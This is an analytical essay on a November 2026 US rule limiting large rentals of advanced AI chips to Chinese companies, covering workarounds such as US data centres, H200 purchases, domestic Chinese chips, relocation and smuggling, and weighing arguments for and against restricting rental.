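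The simplest legal substitute is a data centre in the United States, which the November 2026 rule does not cover. The chips there include the newest Blackwell models. *No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis article (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), says that a Chinese company may also build its own data centre in the United States and use it from abroad. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) explains that selling chips to a company operating in the United States is not an export, even if the company is a subsidiary of a foreign group.

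CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* identifies two Chinese-owned firms that buy this way. One, RiCloud AI, has a parent company in Shenzhen and is on Nvidia's list of preferred partners. Outlook India's *How Nvidia Chips Reach Firms With Chinese Ownership Despite US Curbs* reports that RiCloud agreed in 2026 to lease 300 servers to a Taiwanese company better known for importing whisky, in a deal worth $120 million. The US government has not accused RiCloud or its parent of wrongdoing, and the contract does not show who will use the servers. At the usual eight chips each, the servers would hold about 2,400 chips, a small number compared with the largest overseas leases.

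Nobody has published a figure for how much data-centre capacity Chinese companies rent in the United States. The main constraint on renting there is political. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS control this kind of rental, and Oracle dropped its planned lease to Tencent after officials merely expressed concern. A Chinese developer that moved a two-year training programme to Texas would risk losing access partway through.

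### Buying H200s for use in China

Since January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has considered applications to sell H200-class chips to customers in China case by case. The chip must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000, which admits the H200 at about 15,800 but excludes the B200 at about 36,000. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before export, and the seller must certify that the sale will not delay orders from US customers. Shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to US customers.

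The Institute for Progress (IFP, 2026) estimated in March that these conditions could allow up to one million chips. An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent, so the maximum would roughly match all the computing capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad. But the estimate covers what the rule permits, and BIS does not appear to have published a figure for deliveries. The United States has also put a 25 per cent tariff on the chips, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026).

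Beijing has also obstructed purchases of Nvidia chips. Chinese regulators told companies in August 2025 to stop ordering them, and later barred ByteDance from using them in new data centres, according to Asia Financial's *Nvidia’s Biggest Chinese Buyer Can No Longer Use Its Chips For AI*. Tan describes China's response to the H200 offer as lukewarm. Yet ByteDance and Alibaba applied to install 1.12 million H200s in Southeast Asia, so the companies seem much keener on the chip than their government. They could not get it there either, because BIS by default refuses sales to Chinese companies' sites in third countries.

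The policy may not last. Jensen Huang defended sales of older chips to China at a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December, but it went badly for him. Sinocism's *Kim visit ends; PBoC on AI financing; Nvidia-gate* predicts that controls on shipments to China will tighten.

### Using Chinese-made chips

Chinese companies can buy chips from Huawei and other domestic suppliers without US approval. Tencent is considering moving up to half of its budget for buying and renting Nvidia chips and related hardware to Chinese suppliers in 2027, according to a Reuters report relayed in Hindustan Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance shift AI chip spending to Chinese alternatives* (2026). Alibaba plans to spend more on chips from its own T-Head division. ByteDance plans to spend more on its own designs while continuing to buy from Huawei and another Chinese designer, Cambricon. None of the three has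 settled the amounts, because they are waiting to see how strictly BIS enforces the rule.

Garcia Herrero puts the performance of Huawei's Ascend 950DT and Cambricon's Siyuan 590 at 55 to 75 per cent below the H100's. A buyer would therefore need about two to four of these chips to match one H100, and more than two million to replace a million. China cannot make nearly enough. IFP estimates that a million H200s would be about four times China's output for 2026, which implies production of roughly 250,000 H100-equivalents.

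Production will be hard to expand quickly. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, has limited capacity, and Garcia Herrero notes that AI companies must compete with phone and car makers for it. TSMC has suspended some advanced-chip orders from Chinese designers, according to Hindustan Times.

Long training runs are another difficulty. Triolo told Lin that 2027 would be a critical year for finding out whether Chinese systems can sustain them. Chinese chips are already more useful for inference. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis nevertheless expects some Chinese developers to train at home and run finished models overseas. That would make sense if they kept their best chips in China for training and served foreign users through rentals below the rule's threshold.

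Exporting Chinese chips to a data centre in Malaysia would add a legal risk, because BIS presumes that some Huawei chips were made in violation of US rules. Tan also reports a severe near-term shortage of Chinese AI chips for export.

### Moving to another country

The restriction on large rentals applies in every foreign country, so moving from Malaysia to Japan or Finland does not avoid it. According to Tan, Tencent made a $1.2 billion deal in December 2025 to use 15,000 B200s at a Japanese cloud provider. Those chips have an aggregate TPP of about 540 million, or 45 times the threshold. Garcia Herrero reports that deals in Japan are already under review and that ByteDance's data centres in Finland may be covered.

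One advantage of a country outside the group of five is that an operator there may not need a licence to import chips for local customers, so it can expand more easily. Brazil no longer offers this advantage. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly weighs expanding its Brazil data center project* (2026) reported that ByteDance was considering a second phase of its data centre project at the port of Pecém. One week later, BIS announced that Brazil was in the group.

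Small rentals remain lawful anywhere, though they suit inference much better than training. Most data centres are large enough to exceed the threshold, according to an S&P Global Ratings analyst quoted in the Japanese business magazine Toyo Keizai. Large rentals in third countries are lawful only with a BIS licence. If BIS grants many licences, much of the demand may stay where it is.

### Smuggling

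Chinese companies could get Blackwell chips inside China through smuggling, which is a crime under US law. Nanos and colleagues say their data show that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. That is enough power for about 1.1 million H100s, at roughly 758 per megawatt. This is above Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 but within its range, and it may cover a later date.

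Nanos and colleagues draw their public evidence from trade statistics. By value, China records 75 times more server imports from Taiwan than Taiwan records in server exports to China. Part of this gap is innocent, because China records where goods were made while Taiwan records where it sent them. The category also includes ordinary servers. But the average value of servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia was between $350,000 and $450,000, which is typical of AI servers. From such data, they estimate the trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. This evidence is only suggestive, because an average price cannot identify a particular chip.

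The evidence for individual cases is firmer. Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, used serial numbers to trace a rack of 72 Blackwell chips in Shanghai to a Malaysian customer that had received it in late 2025. Gigabyte said it had obtained the necessary permits and a signed promise not to resell to restricted destinations, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026).

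The new licence for the five countries should make this route harder, but the loss of rented capacity may also raise the price that Chinese buyers will pay. Nanos and colleagues believe that the United States itself is the largest source of smuggled chips, and the licence does nothing to stop chips shipped straight from there to China.

### Should Washington restrict rental at all?

Supporters of the rule argue that if the United States bans the sale of a chip to stop a Chinese company from training advanced models, it makes no sense to let the company train the same models on a rented one. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, said of Chinese developers' remote use of chips in Southeast Asia that "this cannot be tolerated" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

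The argument works for training, but owning a chip has some advantages over renting one. Tan notes that some military uses, such as autonomous weapons, need the hardware on site. Owning also avoids the risk of losing access if relations with Washington get worse. A government worried mainly about these advantages could reasonably ban sales and allow rentals. BIS's stated aim is to limit the training and running of advanced models, so the supporters are right about the purpose of this rule. But their argument also counts against current policy, which still lets Chinese companies rent Blackwell chips in Texas and apply to buy H200s for Beijing.

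Supporters also point to how much computing power Chinese firms rent. Miller, in *Jensen Huang or no Jensen Huang, China has an AI problem*, cites estimates that rental supplies a fifth of Chinese technology companies' AI computing power and could have supplied a third in 2027. Sceptics reply that a single tenant may rent too little to matter. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia, which Tan considers enough to adjust a leading model but far too few to train one. That objection holds for INF Tech, but not for Tencent's 15,000 chips in Japan or the 36,000 planned for ByteDance in Malaysia.

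Opponents argue that renting chips to Chinese firms gives Washington information and leverage. US law allows intelligence agencies to collect information on foreigners from American cloud providers, and a data-centre operator can cut off a tenant, whereas a seller cannot recall a chip. Cutting off access would do more damage if Washington waited until Chinese AI became more threatening. Tan warns that Washington can use this power only once.

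The argument about information is weak for the rentals that the rule covers, since most are with foreign operators whose customers even the host governments cannot identify. It would be a better reason to steer Chinese customers towards American providers. The argument about leverage is stronger. According to Lin, a person familiar with Moonshot's operations said the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year if it lost all overseas computing power. Moonshot is that vulnerable because it was able to rent. But a cut-off cannot take back models that tenants have already trained and downloaded, so the longer Washington waits, the more models they will keep. Supporters of closing rental add that it lets Washington ask for more in return for a licence to buy chips.

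Opponents also say that the rule will drive customers to Chinese suppliers. SMIC's shares rose 7 per cent on the day most others fell, and Tencent's plans also support this claim. However, the shift began before the rule. Feng reported in May that ByteDance was already giving Chinese chips a larger share of its budget, partly to follow Beijing's wishes (*ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom*, 2026). Tang and Tran found in February that permission to buy H200s did not seem to be slowing China's push for its own chips. Chinese chipmakers already have more orders than they can fill, so extra demand will not help them much in 2027.

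The opponents' best reply is that Chinese chipmakers could grow stronger in later years. Guaranteed customers make new factories easier to finance, and engineers who have rewritten their software for Huawei's chips have less reason to return to Nvidia. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted by Lin, expects Chinese models to fall further behind the leading American ones in the near term, but thinks the shift to Chinese chips could make China less vulnerable to supply restrictions over time.

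Chatham House objects more broadly that chips are no longer a lasting bottleneck because developers keep finding ways to do more with fewer of them, and it cites DeepSeek's cheap and competitive models. But more efficient methods also help rivals with more chips, and Chinese companies' own warnings of delay suggest that computing power still limits them. Chatham House does not oppose all controls on rental. Its proposals include thresholds on computing power and checks on who uses advanced systems through the cloud, which resemble parts of the November 2026 rule.

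The cost to American firms is hard to measure. Nvidia booked $104 billion of revenue through its Singapore subsidiary in 2025, according to the Financial Times, but most of the goods sold through it go elsewhere. As long as demand for its chips exceeds supply, Nvidia can sell a server meant for Johor to another buyer. It would lose much more if demand weakened or if the region's operators switched to Chinese chips once those became available.

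The harm to host countries is clearer, but it is uneven. Analysts at Kenanga, a Malaysian investment bank, expect little harm to the builders they follow, which work mostly for Google, Amazon and Microsoft, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* (2026). They think American companies that cannot build fast enough at home may take up some of Malaysia's capacity. Independent operators with Chinese tenants lack that protection. They need licences that their American-owned competitors do not, and they may lose their main customers because of a rule their governments had no part in making.
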